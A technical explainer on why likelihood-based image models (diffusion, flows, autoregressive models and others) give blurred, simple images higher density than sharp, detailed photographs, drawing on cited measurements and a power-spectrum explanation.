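# Why likelihood-based image models give blurry, simple images higher density than sharp, detailed ones

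## What image density and spatial frequency mean

A likelihood-based image model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution over pictures from a large collection of examples. It can generate new pictures, and it can also compute a number for any existing picture, called the picture's density under the model. Unexpectedly, a model trained only on sharp photographs usually gives a blurred copy of a photograph a higher density than the original. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) found that blurring photographs of faces always raised their density.

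A likelihood-based model can give a blurred face higher density than sharp photographs like those it was trained on, even though training makes the average density of the training photographs as high as possible. The opposite might seem to follow, because the total is fixed and raising density on sharp photographs should lower it on pictures unlike them, such as blurred faces. Density would then be a reliable measure of whether a picture belongs with the training data. The blog post *Understanding Likelihood in Diffusion Models* sets out this argument and rejects it. The argument fails because the fixed total is density integrated over all possible images, so a small region can have very high density while containing little of the total probability.

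### Density and probability mass

A 32 by 32 colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, so it is a single point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A density is a function $p(x)$ on that space that is never negative and whose integral over the whole space equals one (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

Density is probability per unit volume. Any exact image has zero probability in a continuous space, so probabilities are assigned to regions. A region's probability, called its probability mass, is the integral of the density over that region, or roughly density times volume when the region is small. Suppose region A has density 1,000 throughout and volume 0.0001, while region B has density 1 throughout and volume 0.9. Every point in A is a thousand times denser than any point in B, but A's mass is 0.1 and B's is 0.9, so about nine in ten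 samples come from B.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, computed the density of 50,000 test photographs and found that the highest was about $10^{14,000}$ times the lowest. With a ratio that large, a dataset of ordinary size should contain no low-density photographs unless low-density images occupy a larger volume than high-density ones by nearly the same factor. Guth and colleagues conclude that they do, so the densest images need not be the ones a model typically generates.

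The fixed total is probability mass, so a model can give nearly all of it to sharp photographs and still assign its highest densities to other images.

Density values also depend on the units of the pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 256, the volume of every region in the 3,072-dimensional space shrinks by a factor of $256^{3072}$, so all densities grow by that factor. A single density value therefore means little on its own, but the ratio between two images' densities under the same model stays the same after rescaling, as long as both densities use the same units.

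### Log-likelihood and bits per dimension

Researchers usually work with the logarithms of numbers this size. The log-likelihood of an image is the logarithm of its density, or of its probability if the model treats pixels as whole numbers. Natural logarithms give it in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

The distinction between density and probability causes a technical problem, because stored images do have whole-number pixels, usually from 0 to 255. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, point out that a continuous model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood on such data, even on images it has never seen, by piling its density into ever narrower spikes at the whole numbers. The usual cure is to add random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to every pixel value before the model sees it. Each stored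 image $x$ then stands for a small cube of volume 1, and the model's probability for it is the integral of the density $q$ over the cube:

$$Q(x) = \int_{[0,1]^D} q(x+u)\,du$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values. Theis and colleagues show that the average log-density on the noisy images can never exceed the average of $\log Q$ on the originals. Spikes no longer help, and researchers can compare continuous models with whole-number ones.

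The standard unit for reporting is bits per dimension. Following the definition in the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026), it is the negative log-likelihood in nats, divided by the number of pixel values and by the natural logarithm of 2:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\ln p(x)}{D \ln 2}$$

The minus sign means that lower is better, so a *lower* number of bits per dimension goes with a *higher* density.

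*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) reports 3.00 bits per dimension for its best model on 32 by 32 colour photographs. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the average is 9,216 bits per picture, a log-likelihood of about −6,388 nats. A model that gave all 256 possible values the same chance would score exactly 8 bits per dimension, since $2^8 = 256$. At this image size, one bit per dimension equals about 2,129 nats. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension between two pictures is 307 bits, which makes one picture about $10^{92}$ times as probable as the other.

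Van den Oord and colleagues note that the figure is the number of bits per colour value that a lossless compressor built on the model would need, apart from a small overhead. Such a compressor would store a high-density image in a small file.

Comparing models takes more caution than comparing pictures under one model. Guth and colleagues list three choices that can each change a reported score by half a bit per dimension or more: how the researchers shrank or augmented the images, how they converted between continuous and whole-number pixels, and whether the score is exact, a bound or an approximation. Published scores can differ even for the same model and benchmark. Guth and colleagues give 3.57 for PixelCNN, an early model, on a 64 by 64 benchmark, while Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give 3.83 in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*. The blur finding avoids most of these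 problems because it ranks different pictures under one fixed model.

### How each kind of model produces a likelihood

A density is hard to build because it must integrate to one. A network can easily output a positive number for every image, but integrating that number over a space of thousands of dimensions is infeasible. Each family of models avoids computing this integral in its own way.

Autoregressive models cut the picture into a sequence and predict one value at a time. The network of van den Oord and colleagues goes through the image row by row. At each pixel it predicts the red value from everything above and to the left, then the green value with the red one known, then the blue value with both known. Each prediction is a list of 256 probabilities that add up to one, so no further normalization is necessary. The chain rule of probability multiplies the predictions together:

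$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Taking the negative base-2 logarithm turns the product into a sum, to which each pixel value adds some number of bits. The sum is the image's exact negative log-likelihood under the model. In a patch of clear sky, the network may give the correct next value a probability of one half, which adds one bit. In gravel, it may have to spread its probability evenly over 64 values, so each pixel value adds six bits.

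A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a point $z = f(x)$ of the same dimension, trained so that the points $z$ look like draws from a simple noise distribution $p_0$, normally a Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives the density:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{df(x)}{dx}\right|$$

In one dimension, let $f(x) = 3x$. An interval of width 0.01 around $x$ becomes an interval of width 0.03 around $3x$, which contains about three times as much noise probability as one of width 0.01 would, so the density at $x$ is three times the noise density at $3x$. In many dimensions, the determinant gives the corresponding scaling factor for volume, and its logarithm is the Jacobian term. With Gaussian noise, the first term is minus half the squared length of $z$, up to a constant, so it is largest for images that land near the origin. Zhai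 and colleagues interpret the two terms as opposing pressures in training, where the first draws images towards the origin and the Jacobian term keeps them from collapsing together there.

Flows also compute exact likelihoods, but they can use only layers whose Jacobian determinant is easy to compute. In the model of Zhai and colleagues, each block shifts and rescales every group of values by amounts that depend on the earlier groups, so the Jacobian term reduces to a sum over the scaling factors. This model reached 2.99 bits per dimension on 64 by 64 photographs and was the first to get below 3 on this benchmark.

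A diffusion model is trained to remove Gaussian noise that has been added to images in graded amounts. This amounts to learning the score, the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises fastest, at every noise level. The network doesn't output a density, so researchers compute one by starting from the image and following a smooth, deterministic path through the noise levels until only noise remains. At each small step they compute the divergence of the path, which measures how fast neighbouring points are spreading apart or closing in. The end point is a sample of Gaussian noise, whose density has a simple formula. The log-density of the image is the log-density of this end point plus the total divergence accumulated along the path. This is the same formula used for flows, applied to a very large number of very thin layers.

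In practice, the computed log-density is approximate. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) explains that the learned score and the numerical path both contain errors, and that the exact divergence takes so much computation in high dimensions that implementations estimate it from random probes. The process is also slow: Guth and colleagues report that computing log-densities for 50,000 images takes more than three hours with an ordinary diffusion network, compared with 12 seconds for their own network, which they trained to output the log-density directly.

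Diffusion models can also move between noise and image along a random path, and when the learned score is imperfect, this path defines a slightly different density from the deterministic one. Earlier work could report only lower bounds on the random path's density. Karczewski and colleagues derived an estimate of it and compared this with the deterministic path's density on 512 generated pictures from each of two models. The correlations were 0.996 and 0.999, so the choice of path hardly matters for ranking pictures.

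Variational autoencoders give only a lower bound on an image's log-likelihood. The model generates an image from a short hidden code, so the image's likelihood is an average over all the codes that could have produced it, which is too large a sum to compute. A second network, the encoder, estimates which codes are relevant, and the model computes the bound from this estimate. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows that the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood equals the divergence between the encoder's estimate and the true distribution of codes for that image. Because this gap varies from image to image, the bound can rank images differently than the likelihood does.

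These autoencoders are also known for generating blurry images, which is a separate issue from the density they assign to images they are given. When several training images share a code, a decoder that minimizes squared error outputs their average, which is blurry. The density ranking also holds for models that generate sharp images.

### Spatial frequency, the power spectrum and blur

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness varies across an image. In a portrait of someone standing in front of a plain wall, the wall might be a little brighter on the left than on the right. Its brightness changes slowly across the whole picture, so it has a low frequency. The hair has a high frequency because it alternates between light and dark every few pixels. The outline of the jaw also needs high frequencies, because low-frequency waves alone cannot add up to a sudden jump in brightness.

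The Fourier transform writes any picture as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. A 32 by 32 picture in one colour has 1,024 pixel values and needs 1,024 wave coefficients. About 256 of these coefficients belong to waves below half the maximum frequency both across and down the picture, and the other three quarters describe finer detail. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) gives this surplus of high-frequency waves as one reason diffusion models often render fine detail poorly and produce pictures with an "airbrushed" look.

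The power spectrum of a set of images is the average squared strength of the waves at each frequency. In photographs, most of the power is at low frequencies, which form the broad areas of light and dark, and power falls steadily as frequency rises. Photographs contain many high-frequency waves, but each is weak.

A blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. In terms of waves, it leaves the slow ones nearly alone and weakens the fast ones. The common Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ pixels multiplies a wave by

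$$e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}, \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi}{\text{wavelength in pixels}}$$

When the blur has a width of one pixel, a wave 32 pixels long keeps 98 per cent of its strength, a wave 4 pixels long keeps 29 per cent, and the shortest possible wave, 2 pixels long, keeps less than 1 per cent. In the portrait, the wall looks unchanged, the face keeps its position and colours, and the hair becomes a smooth dark shape.

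### The image collections

Four collections of photographs recur in the research, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 50,000 of them for training. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house fronts, and its pictures are mostly a few smooth strokes on an even background. Both use the same format, so a model trained on one can score the other without resizing. The pair has become the standard demonstration that density can mislead when compared between datasets. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) recount in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* that models trained on CIFAR-10 can give SVHN digits a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test images.

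FFHQ is a collection of portrait photographs that density studies often use at 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 values per picture. ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers usually shrink them to 64 by 64 pixels (12,288 values) or 32 by 32.

The method used to shrink images also affects the scores. One network design of van den Oord and colleagues needed 3.07 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 but 3.86 on ImageNet at the same 32 by 32 size. They attribute the difference partly to ImageNet's greater variety and partly to its sharper images. CIFAR-10 was most likely shrunk with a different method that left its images blurrier, making neighbouring pixels more alike and so easier to predict. The comparison involves two datasets and two trained networks, so it cannot isolate the effect of blur. Lu and colleagues avoided the difference in datasets by ranking only CIFAR-10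 test images. The top-ranked images had smoother backgrounds and stronger low-frequency structure than the bottom-ranked ones.

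## Measurements: blurring an image raises its density

The simplest way to measure the effect is to blur a photograph by a known amount and compute the density of both versions under the same model. The subject, the number of pixels and the method of computing density stay the same, so any difference between the two densities must come from the blur.

### Blurred portraits

Karczewski and colleagues ran this test on 256-by-256-pixel portraits from FFHQ, using a published diffusion model trained on the same collection. They scored 192 images at each of seven blur strengths: 0 (no blur), 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. If these strengths are Gaussian widths in pixels, as is usual, strength 1 is the one-pixel blur described earlier. Strength 50 would then reduce the longest wave that fits across the picture to 47 per cent of its amplitude and a wave half as long to 5 per cent, leaving little of the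 face except a smear of its average colours.

Blurring raised the density every time, and stronger blur raised it more.

Portraits that the same model generated in the ordinary way averaged 1.01 bits per dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.41. At this image size, one standard deviation corresponds to a density ratio of roughly $10^{24,000}$.

Karczewski and colleagues also compared log-density with the size of each image's PNG file. PNG is a lossless format that stores an image compactly when neighbouring pixels predict one another well, so file size roughly measures how much information the image holds. The correlation between log-density and this measure was 97 per cent, with the smallest files at the highest densities. The figure appears to cover all 1,344 images together, and the seven blur strengths spread both quantities over a very wide range, which raises the correlation. Height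 and weight likewise correlate much more strongly across infants and adults together than among adults alone. The result is good evidence that blur raises density as it shrinks the file, but weaker evidence that file size predicts density among unblurred photographs.

Other ways of simplifying an image also raise its density. Karczewski and colleagues cite an observation by Ben-Hamu and colleagues that pasting a grey patch into an image raises its likelihood under a flow-based model. The patch adds sharp edges along its border, so its plain interior must raise the likelihood more than those edges lower it.

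Further evidence comes from blind deblurring, the problem of recovering a sharp photograph from a blurry one without knowing what blur the camera applied. The standard approach looks for an image $x$ and a blur $k$ that together make the following cost as small as possible, where $y$ is the blurry photograph, $k * x$ is the image $x$ after blur $k$, and $s$ is the strength of the camera noise:

$$\frac{\|k * x - y\|^2}{2s^2} - \log p(x)$$

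The first term is small when the blurred image matches the photograph, and the second is small when the image has a high density. The correct solution pairs the sharp scene with the true blur. The "no-blur" solution takes the blurry photograph itself as $x$ and pairs it with a blur that does nothing. Both match the photograph almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly the same for both, and the choice between them depends on the density. If the blurry photograph has the higher density, the method returns it unchanged.

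Nguyen, Pauwels and Weiss (2025), in *A Morse-Bott Framework for Blind Inverse Problems*, studied this failure with diffusion models trained on portraits, animal faces and ImageNet. They found that the learned densities were consistently higher for blurry images than for sharp ones, and they conclude that a better image model would not fix the method. The method can still work if the search starts close to the correct solution, because that solution is a local minimum of the objective, even though the no-blur solution has a lower value.

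A diffusion network's output should be the gradient of a log-density, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it is the gradient of any function. If it is not, the density value depends slightly on how one integrates the output. Nguyen and colleagues checked their networks at 20 points by testing whether the matrix of the network's derivatives is symmetric, as it must be for a true gradient. The asymmetry was typically between 4 and 5 per cent, which they treat as negligible.

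### Photographs ranked by density

Blur is an artificial change, so blurring images doesn't show whether density also falls with detail among real photographs. Guth and colleagues' scores for 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels and converted to greyscale, help answer that question. They report density in decibels per dimension, calculated by taking the base-10 logarithm of the density, multiplying it by ten and dividing by the number of pixels, which is 4,096. An increase of 10 decibels per dimension multiplies the density by ten for every pixel.

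In this unit, the ratio of about $10^{14,000}$ between the densest photograph and the least dense one is 34.4 decibels per dimension, or a factor of about 2,750 per pixel. The distribution has a long tail at the high-density end and a much lighter one at the low end. It closely follows a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians usually use to model the largest of many random values. On the fitted curve, the middle 80 per cent of photographs lie between about 7 and 17 decibels per dimension.

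The highest-density photographs show small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, while the lowest-density ones are filled with dense, detailed texture. Guth and colleagues also found that a flat grey image had a higher density than all their example photographs, and that an image of random noise had a lower density than any of them. Noise has a lot of high-frequency content and no blur, so it should rank lowest if density falls with fine detail of any kind, meaningful or not. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that pure noise had a far lower density than natural images under their diffusion models.

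Guth and colleagues found similarly lopsided distributions when they trained models on celebrity portraits and on CIFAR-10. The few CIFAR-10 images with unusually high densities were greyscale pictures stored in colour format. Their red, green and blue values are identical, so two thirds of the numbers in the file are redundant. A greyscale picture can be sharp, which suggests that predictability matters as well as blur.

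#### Brightness and contrast

Guth and colleagues separated the effects of brightness and contrast by replacing an image $x$ with $ax + b$ and varying $a$ and $b$. Changing $b$, which makes the whole image lighter or darker, had very little effect on density. Increasing $a$, which raises contrast by widening the range between light and dark, lowered density. Fading a photograph towards flat grey therefore raises its density.

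Blur also lowers contrast, because averaging neighbouring pixels pulls extreme values towards the middle. Karczewski and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of losing detail and lowering contrast. Light blur barely changes the contrast between large areas, so contrast is unlikely to explain the whole result, but a cleaner test would restore each blurred copy's original contrast before scoring it.

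Blending two photographs also lowers contrast, but it usually does not raise density. When Guth and colleagues mixed pairs of medium- or high-density photographs, the density dropped sharply, even when one photograph made up only a small part of the mixture. The blend contains the outlines of both pictures, so it is more complicated than either. When both photographs had low density, the density rose slightly, because mixing two detailed textures produces another detailed texture with a little less contrast.

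#### Sparsity

Guth and colleagues looked for a simple statistic that tracks density and found one in the image's wavelet coefficients. A wavelet is a short, localized ripple, and an image can be written as a sum of such ripples of many sizes at many positions. In a flat area nearly all the coefficients are zero, and in gravel nearly none are. The statistic, called the participation ratio, is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |c_i|\right)^2}{d \sum_i c_i^2}$$

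where the $c_i$ are the $d$ coefficients. If 41 of 4,096 coefficients have the same size and the rest are zero, the ratio is 41/4,096, or about 0.01. If all of them have the same size, it is 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the fraction of ripples an image really uses. Images with a low ratio tended to have a high density, and this one number accounted for a significant part of the variation in log-density. It does not change when every coefficient shrinks by the same factor, so the link between sparsity and density is not simply the contrast effect again.

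The researchers also altered photographs directly, step by step, in the direction that raised their density fastest. After 1,000 steps the photographs were generally smoother, with some visual artefacts. One photograph rose by 8.2 decibels per dimension, to 20.6. Photographs that already had a very high density did not improve. Moving in the opposite direction made the pictures noisier. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar procedure on portraits and got what look like denoised versions of the originals, typically within 10 per cent of the starting image by distance.

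#### How far to trust the values

To check that the densities were not accidents of one training run, Guth and colleagues split the training data in half and trained one network on images from each half. The two networks gave very different densities to the same picture when trained on ten images each, but nearly identical ones when trained on 100,000 each. High-density images needed the most training data before the networks agreed. The test rules out chance differences between training sets, but two networks of the same design could still share an error.

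Around the densest test photographs, the density must form peaks narrower than a single grey level. Guth and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as continuous, so one grey level is a step of 1/256, and each stored photograph corresponds to a cube with sides of that length. If the density were constant across the cube, an image with a density above 24.1 decibels per dimension would have a probability greater than one, which is impossible. The densest test photographs are well above that limit, so their density can't be constant across the cube. The model can learn such narrow peaks because the finest noise in its training was about 120 times smaller than one grey level.

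Theis and colleagues described the same loophole for continuous models of whole-number pixels. Narrow peaks can easily form on a white background, where thousands of pixels hold exactly the same value. The 34.4 decibels therefore partly reflect how computers store pictures. The order of the photographs is more reliable, because models that assign probabilities to whole-number pixels produce a similar order even though they cannot form such peaks.

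### Agreement between different models

Lu and colleagues tested whether that order depends on the type of model. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images from highest to lowest density under each of several networks, then compared the rankings rather than the density values, which aren't comparable across methods.

Two of the networks are autoregressive. PixelCNN++ predicts pixels with a convolutional network, which processes local neighbourhoods, and iGPT uses a transformer, the design behind language models. Glow is a normalizing flow. Guth and colleagues trained the diffusion model on ImageNet and released it, so its results on CIFAR-10 extend their findings to new images but do not independently confirm them.

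The last two, I-JEPA and DINOv2, are not generative models. They turn a picture into a list of numbers that summarizes its content, for use in tasks such as classification, and neither was built to output a density. Lu and colleagues constructed a score for them by analogy with the flow formula. They treated the list of numbers as a draw from a Gaussian and added a Jacobian term. The list is usually shorter than the image, so the Jacobian is not square and has no determinant. They used its singular values $\sigma_i$ instead, which are the stretching factors along its separate directions:

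$$\log \hat{p}(x) = \log p_0(f(x)) + \sum_i \log \sigma_i$$

The result need not integrate to one, so it is a density-like score and not a true density.

Lu and colleagues compared the models' rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one reverses the other. The diffusion model and PixelCNN++ correlated at 0.89, and each correlated with iGPT at 0.75. I-JEPA correlated less with the others, at 0.46 with the diffusion model and 0.49 with iGPT. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two models with a correlation of 0.89 order a random pair of images the same way about 85 per cent of the time. At 0.46 they do so about 66 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50 per cent.

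The 0.89 is remarkable because the two models differ so much. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet to remove noise, while the other was trained on CIFAR-10 to predict pixels in sequence. The diffusion model was also given enlarged copies of the CIFAR-10 images because it takes 64 by 64 pixel inputs.

#### Comparison with measures of simplicity

To find out what the models' similar rankings reflect, Lu and colleagues ranked the same images with two measures that use no trained network. One is the size of the image's JPEG file, and the other is the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which is large for images full of edges and texture. They set the signs so that a positive correlation means simpler images have higher densities.

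| Model | Type | Correlation with JPEG simplicity | Correlation with low pixel-to-pixel variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | autoregressive | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion | diffusion | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | autoregressive | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | image summarizer | 0.58 | 0.59 |

All eight correlations are positive, and the images were not blurred, so these results provide the evidence about ordinary photographs that the pooled PNG figure could not. For PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model, file size predicts density much better than pixel-to-pixel variation does. A photograph of a bird with a crisp outline against a clear sky has a few very large differences between neighbouring pixels, yet it compresses well. Compressibility therefore describes the ranking more accurately than sharpness does, if sharpness means only strong edges.

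JPEG file size is a biased measure of information, however, because it depends on how JPEG treats fine detail. JPEG saves space by storing high frequencies coarsely, on the assumption that people hardly notice them. Lu and colleagues treat both measures as rough proxies.

Lu and colleagues used the diffusion model, I-JEPA and DINOv2 to rank ImageNet photographs of eagles, which are larger than CIFAR-10 images and share one subject. Clean pictures of a single bird still ranked above cluttered ones, which makes it less likely that the CIFAR-10 ranking merely separates subjects, such as planes in the sky from frogs in the grass. The three rankings correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.57 and with JPEG simplicity at 0.51 to 0.66.

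#### Results from other kinds of study

Studies with other aims have found the same pattern. Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2023), in *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics*, used PixelCNN++ to study how visible distortions are to people, and found that it assigned lower probability to cluttered CIFAR-10 images than to smooth ones. They see this as consistent with older findings on the average power spectrum of natural images. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) reports that among typical samples from diffusion models, those with higher density tend to be smoother and less detailed.

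The pattern extends even to a type of model that has no built-in density. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator that turns a short list of random numbers, called a code, into a picture. It trains against a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, worked out a density for such pictures. A code of 100 numbers can reach only a thin, 100-dimensional sheet within the space of all images, so they computed how much the generator stretches the sheet around each picture:

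$$P(x) = P(z)\,\left|\det J^{\mathsf T} J\right|^{-1/2}$$

where $z$ is the code, $x$ the picture and $J$ the generator's Jacobian. Where the generator spreads nearby codes over a large area, the density is low. To score real photographs, which have no known code, they trained another network to predict the log-density from the picture alone.

The densest CIFAR-10 photographs had plain blue backgrounds with a very small object, and photographs with large foreground objects had low density. The same held within single categories such as airplanes and cars. Among handwritten digits, the densest were all 1s, which are a single stroke on an empty background, and the least dense were loopier digits. A network predicts these densities, so they are less exact than those from a flow or an autoregressive model. The estimates are still sensible at the low extreme, where the generated pictures were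 visibly malformed. Low density can therefore reflect either rich detail or a malformed image.

### Exceptions and reversals

None of the generative models in these studies gave sharper or more detailed images a higher density overall. An untested model might, but the results closest to an exception all involve a different kind of score.

The pattern disappears most clearly with DINOv2 on CIFAR-10. Its ranking was almost unrelated to those of the diffusion model (correlation -0.05), PixelCNN++ (-0.07) and iGPT (-0.02). A reversed ranking would have given correlations near -1. DINOv2's ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with I-JEPA's.

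Lu and colleagues suspect that image size explains why DINOv2 departs from the usual order. DINOv2 learned from much larger pictures, and they had to enlarge the 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 images a great deal for it to process them. The eagle photographs support this, since DINOv2 ranked those in much the same way as the other models. But enlargement cannot be the whole explanation, because I-JEPA and the diffusion model also received enlarged images and kept the usual order. They therefore suggest that enlargement combines with something particular to DINOv2's design. DINOv2's score is also not a normalized density, so the exception is weaker evidence against a claim about likelihood-based models.

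The second exception appears when the density is measured on the codes that generate images. Krusinga and colleagues scored images this way as well as by their own density. Each image's score was the Gaussian density of the code that would generate it, ignoring how much the generator stretches the space of codes when mapping it to images. Under this score, the ranking of the airplane photographs no longer depended strongly on complexity. The highest-scoring CIFAR-10 images had a well-defined object filling much of the frame, and the lowest-scoring had odd content, such as a car with its bonnet open or a plane in a green sky.

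Large foreground objects had therefore moved from the bottom of the ranking towards the top, the closest any of these deep models comes to a reversal. However, the score now depended on content and colour, and Krusinga and colleagues do not report that it rewarded sharpness. They had also changed how they trained the GAN for this experiment, so the missing stretching term may not be the only cause of the shift.

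#### Hand-made models that favour sharp images

A real reversal exists in older work on deblurring, where researchers wrote down simple formulas for image probability by hand. Most of these formulas describe gradients, the differences between neighbouring pixels. In photographs most gradients are close to zero and a few are large, so a common choice gives an image with gradients $g_i$ a probability proportional to

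$$\exp\left(-\sum_i |g_i|^{\alpha}\right)$$

A smaller sum means a higher probability. Lowering the exponent $\alpha$ makes the sum depend more on how many gradients are non-zero and less on how large they are.

With realistic exponents, even these formulas usually favour the blurry image. *Convergence Analysis of MAP based Blur Kernel Estimation* (Cho and Lee, 2016) describes how this result caused years of confusion, because deblurring methods built on such formulas often worked anyway. The paper shows that a slightly modified objective function can favour the correct solution under certain conditions. That function scores the image and the blur together, so its success does not mean that the sharp image alone is more probable.

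*Revisiting Bayesian Blind Deconvolution* (2013) explains why blur can either raise or lower the sum. Blur replaces one large gradient with several smaller ones, which makes the gradients less sparse and raises the sum. It also shrinks the gradients overall, which lowers the sum.

A small example shows both effects. The blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. A sharp edge from 0 to 1 has a single gradient of 1, which the blur turns into three gradients of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A bright line one pixel wide has gradients of 1 and -1, which become two of 1/4 and two of -1/4. The sums are as follows.

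| | Sharp, any exponent | Blurred, exponent 0.8 | Blurred, exponent 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1 | 1.23 | 2.39 |
| Thin line | 2 | 1.32 | 3.03 |

At an exponent of 0.8, the formula gives the sharp edge a higher probability than the blurred edge, but the blurred line a higher probability than the sharp line. Blurring weakens fine detail more than a large edge because the positive and negative gradients of fine detail partly cancel. At 0.2, the sharp version has the higher probability in both cases. For the thin line, the more probable version changes at an exponent of exactly 0.5.

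*Revisiting Bayesian Blind Deconvolution* reports the same pattern in one-dimensional signals and in patches of a real photograph. For strong edges, the sharp version scored better at any exponent up to 1, while finer structures required a much smaller exponent. As the exponent fell, the sharp version scored better in a larger share of patches. These comparisons allowed the recovered image to differ slightly from an exact match, so the cost they measure combines that mismatch with the probability formula.

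The exponents that favour sharp images do not match real photographs, for which common estimates lie between 0.5 and 0.8. *Revisiting Bayesian Blind Deconvolution* points out that the blurry image may often be more probable under the true statistics. It recommends a very sparse formula because it separates sharp from blurry images well, and states that real images need not follow it. The recommended formula makes the probability of each gradient proportional to $1/|g|$. The area under that curve is infinite, so no constant can turn it into a proper density.

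*Blind Image Deblurring* (2022), a review of the field, describes another measure that distinguishes sharp images from blurry ones: the sum of the absolute gradients divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above, blurring raises this ratio from 1 to 1.63 for the edge and from 1.41 to 2 for the line, so a method that favors low values will pick the sharp version. Halving an image's contrast leaves the ratio unchanged, so blurring can't lower it just by shrinking the gradients.

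The ratio has almost the same formula as the participation ratio of Guth and colleagues, which squares it and divides by the number of coefficients. But a low value of this ratio goes with sharpness, whereas a low participation ratio goes with high density. This ratio is computed from gradients, which compare only neighbouring pixels, and blur raises it by spreading each edge over more pixels. The participation ratio is computed from wavelets of many sizes, most of them small. Blur removes the small wavelets and leaves the large ones, so a blurred photograph can use fewer wavelets in total even though its edges are wider.

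## The power spectrum explanation

Photographs have little power at high spatial frequencies, and blur reduces it further. The simplest explanation of the density ranking uses only these two facts. It treats the distribution of photographs as a Gaussian whose variance at each frequency equals the power spectrum at that frequency. A few lines of algebra then give the effects of blur and noise on density.

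### The power law

The power spectrum of natural images roughly follows $1/f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the spatial frequency and $\alpha$ is often close to 2, according to *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022). On logarithmic axes, the spectrum is close to a straight line. Xiao, Yariv and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation*, give a typical range of 2 to 3 for $\alpha$.

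With an exponent of 2, doubling a wave's frequency divides its average power, or squared strength, by four. Waves in a 32 by 32 picture run from 1 to 16 cycles across its width, so the finest have about 1/256 of the power of the coarsest. With an exponent of 3, the fraction is 1/4,096. The fine waves still matter because the density formula counts each wave separately.

### The log-density of a Gaussian with this spectrum

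Natural images have roughly the same statistics at every position. Hepburn and colleagues explain that the strengths of different waves are therefore uncorrelated, and that the variance of each strength is the average power at its frequency. In a Gaussian distribution, uncorrelated quantities are also independent, so the density of an image is a product of one-dimensional Gaussians, one for each wave.

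Let $c_i$ be the $D$ wave coefficients of an image after subtracting the average image, and let $v_i$ be their variances. Then

$$\log p(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{c_i^2}{2v_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \ln(2\pi v_i)$$

Changing from pixels to suitably scaled waves only rotates the space, so volumes stay the same and the formula needs no Jacobian term. The second sum is the same for every image, so only the first affects how they rank. The first sum is smallest when all the coefficients are zero.

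A filter multiplies each coefficient by some factor $h_i$. If every factor lies between 0 and 1, the log-density changes by

$$\log p(x_{\text{filtered}}) - \log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} (1 - h_i^2)\,\frac{c_i^2}{2v_i} \;\geq\; 0$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so a filter that only shrinks coefficients never lowers the density. It raises the density whenever it shrinks a nonzero coefficient. Gaussian blur is such a filter, and the result holds for any starting image, even one that looks nothing like a photograph.

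For a typical image, $c_i^2$ equals $v_i$ on average, so the expected gain is half the sum of $1 - h_i^2$, which doesn't depend on the variances. A blur one pixel wide gains about 0.46 nats per pixel value, or 0.66 bits per dimension. Even a Gaussian with equal power at all frequencies would give blurred samples a higher density than the originals. The power law explains why blur raises the density so much while changing the pixels so little, and why a small amount of noise lowers it so much, but it isn't needed to explain why blur raises the density at all.

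### An example with two frequency bands

Suppose an image has 3,072 coefficients, half in a low-frequency band with variance 1 and half in a high-frequency band with variance 0.01. In a typical image, the squared term for each coefficient lowers the Gaussian log-density by about half a nat, regardless of band. Setting all 1,536 high-band coefficients to zero therefore raises the log-density by about 1,536 × 0.5 = 768 nats, or 0.36 bits per dimension. The filtered image has about $10^{333}$ times the density of the original, although the high band held only about 1 per cent of the pixel variance.

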